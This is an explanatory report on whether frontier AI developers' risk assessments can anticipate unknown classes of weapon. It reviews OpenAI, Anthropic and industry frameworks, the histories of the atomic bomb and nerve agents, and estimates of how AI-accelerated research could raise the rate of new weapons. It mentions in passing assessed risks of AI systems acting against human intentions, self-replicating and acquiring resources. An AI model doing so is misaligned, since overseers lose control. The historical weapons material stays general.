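# AI and the Invention of New Classes of Weapon: Can Unknown Threats Be Assessed?

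## What is a new class of weapon, and what do AI assessments cover?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these systems test whether the models could help someone cause mass harm. The tests cover a short list of dangers, usually some or all of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN, the four established categories of weapon of mass destruction), cyberattacks, and the behaviour of the AI systems themselves.

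Every weapon on that list is already known. A model that can do original research might help someone find a weapon that is not on it. Here, a new class of weapon means one that harms by a mechanism no existing category covers. Whether AI could help invent one is a question about technology, separate from the methodological question of whether anyone can assess the danger before the weapon has been identified. Even someone who doubts that such weapons are coming may want an answer to the second question.

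### How developers test for weapons risk

A test of this kind starts from a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. Developers adopted the practice from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The term fits weapons well enough, but Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that it implies a person or group who means harm, and that some AI risks have no such actor.

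OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which dangers to measure and how to respond, contains a typical case. A novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, uses a model to get the expert knowledge and laboratory guidance they lack, and carries out an attack with a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI wants to know the uplift, which is how much more that person could achieve with the model than without it. It uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, because AI systems are now among the ordinary tools that anyone can use.

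A capability evaluation then measures what the model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Where OpenAI needs more evidence, it adds slower work such as laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Nobody can test the real outcome, so the automated tests measure proxies, which are indirect signs of that outcome. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release.

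A developer compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls this level High in the novice case, and undertakes not to release a model that reaches it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws, OpenAI says it has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

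The threat model is the first of these steps, and each later step depends on the one before it. If testers cannot describe the weapon, or at least the harm, they have no task to give the AI model and no baseline of performance without AI for comparison.

### Known weapons, new agents and new classes

AI could make a known weapon easier to obtain, so that more people could get hold of it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of people with little skill building chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. The weapon and its effects are already familiar, and so to a large extent are the defences.

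AI could also help someone make a new agent within a known category, such as a pathogen that no laboratory has ever seen. OpenAI has a higher threshold for this, called Critical, which a model reaches if it enables an expert to develop something comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds, for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the novel threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it instead of recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds), and if the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

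The atomic bomb, viewed from before the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938, is the obvious example of a new class of weapon. Every explosive then in use released chemical energy, and a list of weapon types from 1937 would have had no heading for a device that released nuclear energy. Even a careful team that tested research tools against that list would not have been testing for the bomb.

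This report is about new classes of weapon, but it also covers new agents because they provide the closest available evidence. A model has to contribute to a discovery to help with a new agent, whereas helping with a known weapon may require little more than explaining existing knowledge. If models proved poor at finding new agents, where data and theory are plentiful, it would be surprising if they were good at finding new mechanisms. Success at finding new agents would be weaker evidence that they could find new mechanisms, because the history of disease gives someone looking for a new pathogen a rough idea of what success looks like, and nobody has such measures for a mechanism that no one has described. Chin wrote in September 2025 that there were no credible claims yet of AI models suggesting previously unknown pathways to biological weapons, but that was a year ago, and developers have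 since released much stronger models.

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry, "novel" means a new agent in an existing category, not a new class of weapon. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to the idea of a new class when it lists "introducing entirely new risk categories" as one way a model might heighten risk, but it does not develop the point.

The line between a new agent and a new class of weapon is not sharp, and treaties and statutes draw it differently. Mirror bacteria are a borderline case. These hypothetical bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. They would be called biological agents because they would be alive, but no known pathogen is built that way.

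### Degrees of ignorance

An unspecified threat is a possible danger for which no one has yet written a threat model. People can be ignorant of a threat in different ways, which call for different remedies.

Researchers have named some threats that nobody has finished analyzing. OpenAI lists such threats as Research Categories, which are areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its conditions for regular measurement. One is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI says it plans to write better threat models and tests for these areas. That may be slow and difficult, but the researchers know which threats they are studying.

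A threat can also be known to a few people who cannot or will not tell the rest. Nuclear weapons are a partial example. Their existence and basic information about their design are public, but the expertise needed to make a working one is classified. OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". A fuller example would be a weapon whose principle was itself secret, so that the people testing an AI model would not know to ask about it. In such cases a threat model may well exist, but the testers do not have it, and doing more research themselves is a poor substitute for being told.

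Then there are threats that no one has thought of yet. Nobody can give a current example, and historical examples can be recognised only in retrospect. A developer cannot ask a government for the missing information, because no government has it. These threats give the strongest reason to doubt that assessment is possible at all, and an argument that works for a named but unanalysed threat does not automatically apply to them.

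### What developers test in late 2026

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found an emerging consensus around three risk domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers AI systems that act against human intentions, and systems that speed up AI research so much that oversight falls behind. Every member's policy included risks from at least two of the three domains. The developers' own documents categorise these risks somewhat differently.

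| Document | Main domains | Named, but not yet measured or still at an early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | CBRN; cyber; autonomous behaviour | Methods for assessing autonomous behaviour |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological; four kinds of autonomous or deceptive behaviour |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | CBRN; cyber; loss of control | Harmful manipulation; threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons |
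| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated AI research | Automated research in other fields, weapons development among them |

The risks that AI companies assess change over time. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A year later, harmful manipulation appeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That framework covers the same four domains that Chin finds in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So what a company assesses depends partly on what lawmakers ask for and how large a harm has to be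 before it counts. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The rest of the industry covers similar domains, but fewer of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve developers and found that nine monitored between two and four domains. Only Google DeepMind covered all four of cyberattack, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated machine-learning research. Most developers did not explain why they had left other domains out. Cohere, a smaller developer, said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, along with AI autonomy and self-replication, partly because studies of them often lacked clear threat models, a reason that bears directly on unspecified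 threats.

OpenAI's conditions have much the same effect. It regularly measures a category of danger only if the danger meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with earlier tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI system to the harm. "Measurable" means that someone can build or adopt a test that tracks the danger closely. An unspecified threat fails both of these criteria, however severe it might be, so the rule selects for dangers that people already understand fairly well. The rule is still sensible, because a company that tried to test for everything imaginable would never finish. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns developers against becoming overly speculative.

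Broadly, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when there is a real chance that it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, one with "no ready precedent". OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out this level of cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. A developer can therefore find that a model may enable new forms of attack, provided the developer was already testing for attacks of that general kind.

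Developers can add a danger to the list of those they assess even if it has no historical precedent, as they did with autonomous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum describes such behaviour as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. Developers could still include it because people had already described in some detail what they feared. They can't do the same for a new class of weapon that nobody has described.

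### Provisions for "unknown or emerging risks"

The Frontier Model Forum devotes one paragraph to dangers beyond the current list. It reports that some developers research "unknown or emerging risks", which could involve investigating how people use their models after release or consulting experts from fields outside the domains now in scope. Developers then judge any risk they find by the same criteria as other extreme risks: how much the model adds to the danger, how severe the harm would be, whether a credible pathway leads to it, and how fast and how reversible it is.

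Both forms of research seem worth doing, because they can find different threats. Consultation is best suited to finding threats that specialists already worry about but AI developers have not heard of. It could also uncover a threat that only a few people know about, if they are free to discuss it. Studying actual use can in principle detect a threat that no expert predicted, but only after a user has begun to work on it, and only if the reviewer recognises the danger. Requiring a credible pathway then brings back the original difficulty, because a half-formed idea for a weapon will seldom have one.

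None of the twelve developers whose policies Stelling and colleagues assessed committed to a process for finding new risk domains. All twelve scored between 0 and 10 per cent for finding unknown risks, where 10 per cent means that the policy barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". The scores predate February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the assessed version of its policy.

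The scores also measure only what companies promise in their published policies. A developer may search for unknown dangers without having promised to, so the low scores do not necessarily contradict the Forum's report that some unnamed developers do such research.

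## How have new classes of weapon appeared in the past?

For some classes of weapon, historians know who first saw the danger, when, and on what evidence. Nuclear weapons and nerve agents are two contrasting examples. Physicists worked out the principle of the nuclear bomb largely in public. A German chemist discovered nerve agents while looking for pesticides, and his government kept them secret until the last weeks of the Second World War in Europe.

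### Nuclear weapons, 1933 to 1945

The idea of an atomic bomb is older than the science behind it. H. G. Wells described atomic explosions in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. According to the Nuclear Museum, the novel started the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard's fascination with atomic energy. Wells could describe the harm but had no workable mechanism, so his readers could not check his idea.

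On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, reviewed atomic research at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a summary of his talk in the journal *Nature*, reports his warning that hopes of drawing power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends the remark, which now looks like a blunder, as reasonable in context, because Rutherford was discussing beams of protons, a very inefficient way to release nuclear energy. The post also relates the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford suspected neutrons might work better and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, the most authoritative public judgement of 1933 was deliberately misleading, and asking experts may fail to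 reveal a threat even when they suspect one.

Szilard read a summary of the speech and was unconvinced. That autumn he reasoned that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the chain reaction would release enormous amounts of energy. He applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examined the patent on his blog Restricted Data, concludes that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Szilard did not know which element would work, and much of his scheme relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks it was quite reasonable to dismiss him at the time.

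The War Office did so after giving him a hearing. In September 1935 Szilard explained his ideas to the director of radiological research at Woolwich, and on 8 October Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, wrote that the department saw no reason to keep the specification secret. The Navy kept it secret instead. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. His letter was dated 21 December 1938.

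That same month the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains that physicists had been causing fission in their laboratories since 1934 without recognising it. They thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus was breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people took notice.

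In the six years before fission became public, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. By Ord's account, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week of the news. Szilard reinstated his patent and tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet. Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10 per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

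In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn confirmed in a single afternoon that fission releases neutrons, using rented radium and a borrowed $2,000. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published similar findings that month, and in April it published a measurement suggesting that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, summarises a case study by Katja Grace in *New report* (2015), which credits Joliot-Curie's publication with causing several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, about four months after its discovery.

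The first full threat model of an atomic bomb was the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote for the British government. They estimated the blast and the spread of radioactivity, and judged that Germany might already be developing the weapon, since all the relevant theory had been published. They suggested watching for signs such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of a particular Munich chemist. They thought that no shelter would help on a large scale and that the most effective reply would be the threat of a similar bomb. They identified their estimate of how much purified uranium a bomb would need as the main weakness in their case. Based on the figures in Reed (2025), *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, that estimate was too low by a factor of more than seventy. The threat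 model was still good enough to act on because the mechanism and the broad scale of the harm were right.

A British committee took up the memorandum. Frisch and Peierls could advise the committee but not join it, because they were refugees. In the United States, Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 had led only to a small advisory committee. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that by 1941 the Americans thought bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort. When the British committee sent over a report concluding the opposite, the American chairman did not share it with his colleagues. A visitor from Britain eventually had to argue the case in person, and a real programme to build a bomb began only in late 1942. The United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945, almost twelve years after Szilard's idea and six years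 and eight months after the discovery of fission.

### Nerve agents, 1936 to 1984

The poison gases of the First World War mostly attacked the lungs, eyes and skin. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and they kill in far smaller doses. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made the first of them, later called tabun, in December 1936. He was looking for better insecticides, and he discovered how dangerous tabun was to people only when he and an assistant fell ill from a slight exposure.

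A little evidence had been public since 1932, when two chemists in Berlin, Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger, reported that the vapour of related compounds blurred their sight and made it hard to breathe. A toxicologist who took that report seriously could perhaps have specified the threat four years early, but there is no sign that any military did.

German law required companies to report inventions of possible military value, so IG Farben reported tabun, and Schrader demonstrated it to army chemists in 1937. The army classified the work, and in 1938 Schrader's group found a more toxic agent, sarin. A factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, began producing tabun in 1942 and made roughly 12,000 tonnes. Schrader had a working substance to show the army, and institutions reacted much faster than they had to Szilard, who could offer only an argument about an element he had not found.

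British chemists studied a weaker related family of compounds during the war, so the Allies had the necessary chemistry. But they did not know that some compounds of this kind were many times deadlier than anything in their own arsenals. In 1943 a captured German chemist described the new agent to British interrogators, but the report led to no serious countermeasures. The Allies did not understand what Germany had until April 1945, when their troops captured the shells.

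Germany never used nerve agents in battle, and historians still debate why. One possible reason is that Otto Ambros, a senior IG Farben chemist, is supposed to have told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. Iraq used tabun against Iran in the 1980s, and United Nations investigators confirmed it in 1984, some 47 years after Schrader's discovery. For the Allies, the six years or so between the discovery and the start of large-scale production are more relevant than the time to first use, which makes the threat look slow. During those six years, they had no defence prepared and did not know they needed one.

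### What the cases suggest for assessment

In both cases, general scientific progress came before the threat model. Frisch and Peierls could not have written their memorandum in 1937, however clever or well funded they were, because nobody had yet recognised fission. Before then, an assessor could have noticed at most that nuclear physics was moving fast. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and the Joliot-Curies had found artificial radioactivity in 1934. These discoveries were reasons to watch the field, but they did not give an assessor a way to test for a bomb.

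Szilard looked for a nuclear chain reaction and failed to find one. Hahn discovered fission with no bomb in mind, and Schrader discovered nerve agents while looking for insecticides. Monitoring aimed only at people with hostile intentions would have missed both discoveries when they were made. It might have caught the work that followed, since the military became interested within months.

A few experts also saw the danger of nuclear weapons well before institutions did. This lends some support to consulting specialists, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the ways to look for unknown risks, but the results depend heavily on timing. A panel of leading physicists in mid-December 1938 would probably have reported no threat, since even Szilard was about to drop the idea. Two months later, several members of the same panel would have thought a chain reaction possible, though they would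 have disagreed about how likely it was. A consultation held every few years could easily have come too early to detect this change.

A late assessment could still be useful because an atomic bomb took so long to build. Ord estimates that at its peak the American programme employed about a thousandth of the population. Making nerve agents in quantity also required a large factory. In both cases, governments had several years between when somebody could have written a threat model and when a weapon was ready. A weapon that a small group could make with ordinary equipment would leave much less time, and neither case shows how useful an assessment would be then.

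A fair number of Germans knew about tabun from 1937, so the Allies might have learned of it through better intelligence or by paying more attention to the 1943 prisoner. Secrecy can also reveal a weapons programme. In 1940 Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals. The Allies had no comparable clue about nerve agents, or did not notice one.

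### What so small a sample leaves out

The two cases behind these lessons are not really independent. Both discoveries took place in Germany within about two years of each other, while the major powers were preparing for war and ready to pay for new weapons. A discovery in a calmer decade might have gone unused for much longer.

Wellerstein told Grace that most histories present Szilard simply as a visionary by leaving out his mistakes, and that even a funded search would have started with elements far from uranium. Szilard's early thinking mainly prepared him to recognize what fission meant, which was a real advantage but a smaller one than having predicted the bomb. When news of fission arrived, he saw its meaning at once. In a letter quoted by OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of a US government history, he wrote that it revived "all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935.

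A more serious problem is that the ideas that failed are mostly unknown. Coombes's letter is famous only because Szilard turned out to be partly right. The War Office must have turned away many other inventors, and nobody has counted how many of them sounded just as plausible. A few failures, such as the hafnium bomb, are well known, but they are not a representative sample either. Without a record of the failures, nobody can tell how often a lone expert's warning deserves belief, and acting on every such warning could have been very expensive.

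### A crude historical rate

If nuclear weapons and nerve agents each count as a new class of weapon, two have appeared in the past hundred years, or 0.02 a year. If new classes arrive at random at a constant rate *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), or about 18 per cent for a decade. The estimate depends on what counts as a new class. Nerve agents are chemical weapons, so they count only if a new way of poisoning people makes a new class. Someone who counts headings on the lists that AI developers use today would leave out nerve agents and add radiological weapons and cyberattack.

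| What counts as a new class | Weapons counted, 1926–2026 | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| A new mechanism that can destroy a city | Nuclear (1) | 10% |
| A new mechanism, even within an older category | Nuclear, nerve agents (2) | 18% |
| A new heading on developers' lists | Nuclear, radiological, cyberattack (3) | 26% |
| All of these, with the hydrogen bomb counted separately | Five | 39% |

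Even with the definition fixed, two events provide little information about the underlying rate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one new class in four centuries to seven in one century. This interval assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because the two discoveries were so close together, but two events are too few to test the assumption.

The rate also depends on the period chosen. On the strictest definition, no new class has appeared since 1945, so a count starting in 1946 would give a rate of zero. The count also leaves out any weapon that a government still keeps secret. An Allied official making the same calculation in 1944 would have left out nerve agents, although Germany already had thousands of tonnes of them. As a base for estimating what AI might add, the history supports a rate of somewhere between one and five new classes a century, but not a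 much more precise figure.

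## Why might AI produce weapons that no one has thought of?

Historically, one to five new classes of weapon have appeared per century, all from research done by people. If AI systems come to do much of the world's research, new classes might appear faster. Those who expect this give different arguments, which do not apply equally well to every kind of weapon.

### More research in less time

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This difference has little effect while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, total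 research effort grows at roughly the pace of AI. Even in their conservative scenario, where power shortages prevent developers from using more computing power for training, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

They expect the results to include new weapons and name several candidates, but warn that their list of challenges leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". To illustrate the speed, they imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first bomb test would then have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, instead of more than six and a half years. German officials would have held their secret meeting on fission 12 days after the discovery, instead of four months. Committees would still take just as long to meet and decide, so a government would lose most of its time to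 assess the bomb.

*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes much the same case. It cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Amodei's company sells AI, so his forecast adds little independent support.

The need for experiments may limit how much AI can speed up research, because some experiments cannot be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times more AI research than their basic calculation does. They also point out that the slowest field does not set the average pace of research. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up a great deal, and high-energy physics and drug development much less.

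For new weapons, this unevenness may matter more than the average. Hahn and Schrader both made their discoveries in the laboratory. If most new mechanisms of harm come from experimental fields, a figure for technology as a whole will overstate how much faster they are discovered.

### How much faster would new classes arrive?

Two new classes of weapon in the past century give a rate of 0.02 a year, or an 18 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. Suppose AI multiplies the world's research effort by ten. If the rate also rises tenfold, the chance becomes 86 per cent. If the rate grows only with the square root of research effort, it rises to about 3.2 times its old level and the chance is 47 per cent. The gap between these two estimates comes entirely from the assumption about how the rate scales with research.

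Economists have studied a related question, which is how technological progress responds to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula:

*g* = *α* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology already reached, and *α* is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplication, because people working at the same time often do the same work. Progress would be proportional to research effort if λ were 1, and to the square root of research effort if λ were 0.5. The exponent β accounts for easy ideas running out.

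MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5, and another study that suggests a value closer to 1 for AI. In that study, about half of the apparent duplication came from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew, which need not happen with copies of an AI system. If the rate at which new classes of weapon appear is proportional to the amount of research raised to the power of 0.75, ten times as much research gives a 68 per cent chance of a new class within a decade.

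That calculation ignores the fact that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. MacAskill and Moorhouse put β, which measures this effect, at 2.4, with research effort normally growing 4 per cent a year and technology 1.25 per cent. If research effort jumps tenfold and then grows at its usual pace, *A*^β, where *A* is the level of technology, rises from 1 to 1 + 10^0.75 × (e^0.3 − 1), or about 2.97, in ten years. Technology improves by 57 per cent, which would ordinarily take about 36 years. If new classes of weapon appear in step with technological progress, the chance of at least one in that decade is 52 per cent.

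MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. So even these advocates of acceleration do not believe that tenfold research brings tenfold progress. The 86 per cent figure fits their 600-fold case much better than a tenfold increase.

They also try a less favourable formula, which assumes that researchers increasingly have to wait for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Progress then grows with the logarithm of research effort, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

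| Effect of tenfold research on the rate of new classes | New classes a year | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 18% |
| Grows with the logarithm | 0.055 | 42% |
| Grows with the square root | 0.063 | 47% |
| Exponent of 0.75, easy ideas run out | 0.073 on average | 52% |
| Exponent of 0.75 | 0.112 | 68% |
| Proportional | 0.200 | 86% |

The past century provides a rough test of whether new classes of weapon appear in proportion to research. According to Bloom and colleagues, the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. If new classes had appeared in proportion to research, and research had grown steadily, only about 2 per cent of the century's new classes should have appeared before 1939. Nuclear fission and nerve agents both date from before then. This is only weak evidence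 against proportional scaling, because there are just two cases and the approach of war may explain both.

Nobody seems to have measured how the discovery of new weapons responds to research effort. The economists' estimates are of productivity across whole economies, and weapons research could easily differ. The historical rate of discovery is uncertain too. If the true rate is one new class in four centuries, near the bottom of the confidence interval, even a tenfold increase gives only a 22 per cent chance of a new class in a decade.

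### Thousands of cheap attempts

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory base their argument less on the pace of science than on the cost of trying ideas that fail. Their example is a team of half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who look for a new way to break codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

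On those figures, an AI attempt costs well under a dollar, so the AI system would be more cost-effective even if each of its attempts were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's. If each attempt has one chance in ten thousand of working, ten thousand independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Generous and colleagues call this approach "scientific strip-mining". But attempts by copies of one AI model would not be fully independent, because the copies share blind spots.

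The argument depends on having a well-defined problem and an easy way to check answers. Suppose that one idea in ten thousand would work, and that a computer test wrongly passes one bad idea in a hundred. Testing ten thousand ideas would then produce about a hundred false leads for each real one. If only laboratory experiments can tell them apart, most of the effort saved is lost.

All of this suits codebreaking, where a computer can confirm the answer, and some searches for better designs of existing weapons, such as shaped charges, another of their examples. It suits the search for a new class of weapon less well, because a searcher who specified the harm but left the mechanism open would need a test that works for mechanisms nobody has studied. For example, a simulation built in 1937 from accepted nuclear physics would probably have missed fission. The most likely exceptions are weapons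 that consist of software or whose mechanism is mathematical.

In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. This gave them little reassurance, because a country that made one would try to hide it. They want the national laboratories to search for such breakthroughs themselves, partly because no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents would find.

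### Joining fields whose specialists never meet

Many inventions combine ideas that already existed separately. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans of how links between scientists affect discovery. When the people who knew the relevant concepts were several contacts apart, the discovery of important new materials slowed by more than 50 per cent on average, and in some cases was delayed by more than a decade. An AI system that has absorbed the literature of every field can combine such concepts without waiting for the people who know them to come into contact.

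A thousand specialities can be combined into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and no human institution could bring experts together to discuss them all. An AI system could at least examine each pair, although nearly all of them would lead nowhere, and checking the resulting ideas would still be difficult.

For example, an AI system that had read both chemistry and toxicology could perhaps have connected Lange and von Krueger's public report of 1932 with weapons before Schrader made the nerve agent tabun.

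Fission is a harder case. Noddack suggested in print in 1934 that the nucleus was breaking up, so an AI system with access to the journals could have found the idea. But it would also have found that the leading physicists disagreed with her, and nothing in the literature settled the matter. A system trained to predict expert opinion would most likely have agreed with the physicists.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have a similar worry about science in general. They argue that AI could slow progress if it makes better predictions from incorrect theories, because researchers would then keep those theories for longer. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) contrast this view with that of Microsoft's chief executive, whose company aims to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Pruet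 and colleagues think the evidence increasingly favours acceleration, but they report "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so the two papers are not independent, but the later one is more cautious about what is known.

Recombination seems the most relevant of these arguments, because it explains how a weapon that no one has thought of could come from facts that are already public. It would not apply to a weapon that depends on a crucial fact still undiscovered.

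### Bostrom's urn and Ord's one in thirty

The arguments so far concern how often new weapons might appear, not how bad the worst of them might be. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than care, and a technology cannot be un-invented once it has been discovered.

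His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the question open, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

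Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. In this picture, AI lets people draw faster without changing what is in the urn. Most new classes of weapon would not be black balls, his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. He counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because they turned out to be hard to make.

Having drawn no black ball from the urn so far offers little reassurance, according to *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on an online forum. The post uses Laplace's rule, an old formula for the chance of something that has never happened. Under this rule, after *n* draws with no black ball, the chance that at least one will appear in the next *m* draws is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If people are about to make as many inventions as in all of history, that chance is nearly one in two.

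This result comes largely from the starting assumption that every proportion of black balls is equally likely, and the post acknowledges that the model may be too naive. Inventors also do not draw blindly. Some inventions make later ones less dangerous, just as advances in medicine have made many diseases less dangerous.

Toby Ord gives a much lower figure in his book *The Precipice*. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimates a 1 in 30 chance that "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", meaning man-made dangers that nobody has yet identified, will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so unforeseen dangers account for about a fifth of it.

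*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes Ord's figures, including the 1 in 30, as personal estimates, and quotes his warning that they are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. The 1 in 30 also covers more than weapons. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could include discoveries in physics not yet understood, and mentions the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might produce something that would destroy the planet. Researchers who examined that fear found no basis for it.

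Ord's estimate is compatible with the historical rate. At 0.02 new classes of weapon a year, the expected number in a century is two. If those weapons were the only source of unforeseen risk, each would need roughly a 1 in 59 chance of causing an existential catastrophe to produce his estimate of 1 in 30. A person could therefore be fairly confident that new classes of weapon will appear and still think most of them would fall far short of ending civilisation.

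### Weapons for states and weapons for anyone

Bostrom's main example of a black ball is "easy nukes". He imagines that Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with everyday materials. Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but explaining why would spread the secret, and few would listen without an explanation. Other physicists would find the method anyway. Bostrom expects many cities would be destroyed, because among billions of people a few would use such a weapon even if it meant their own deaths.

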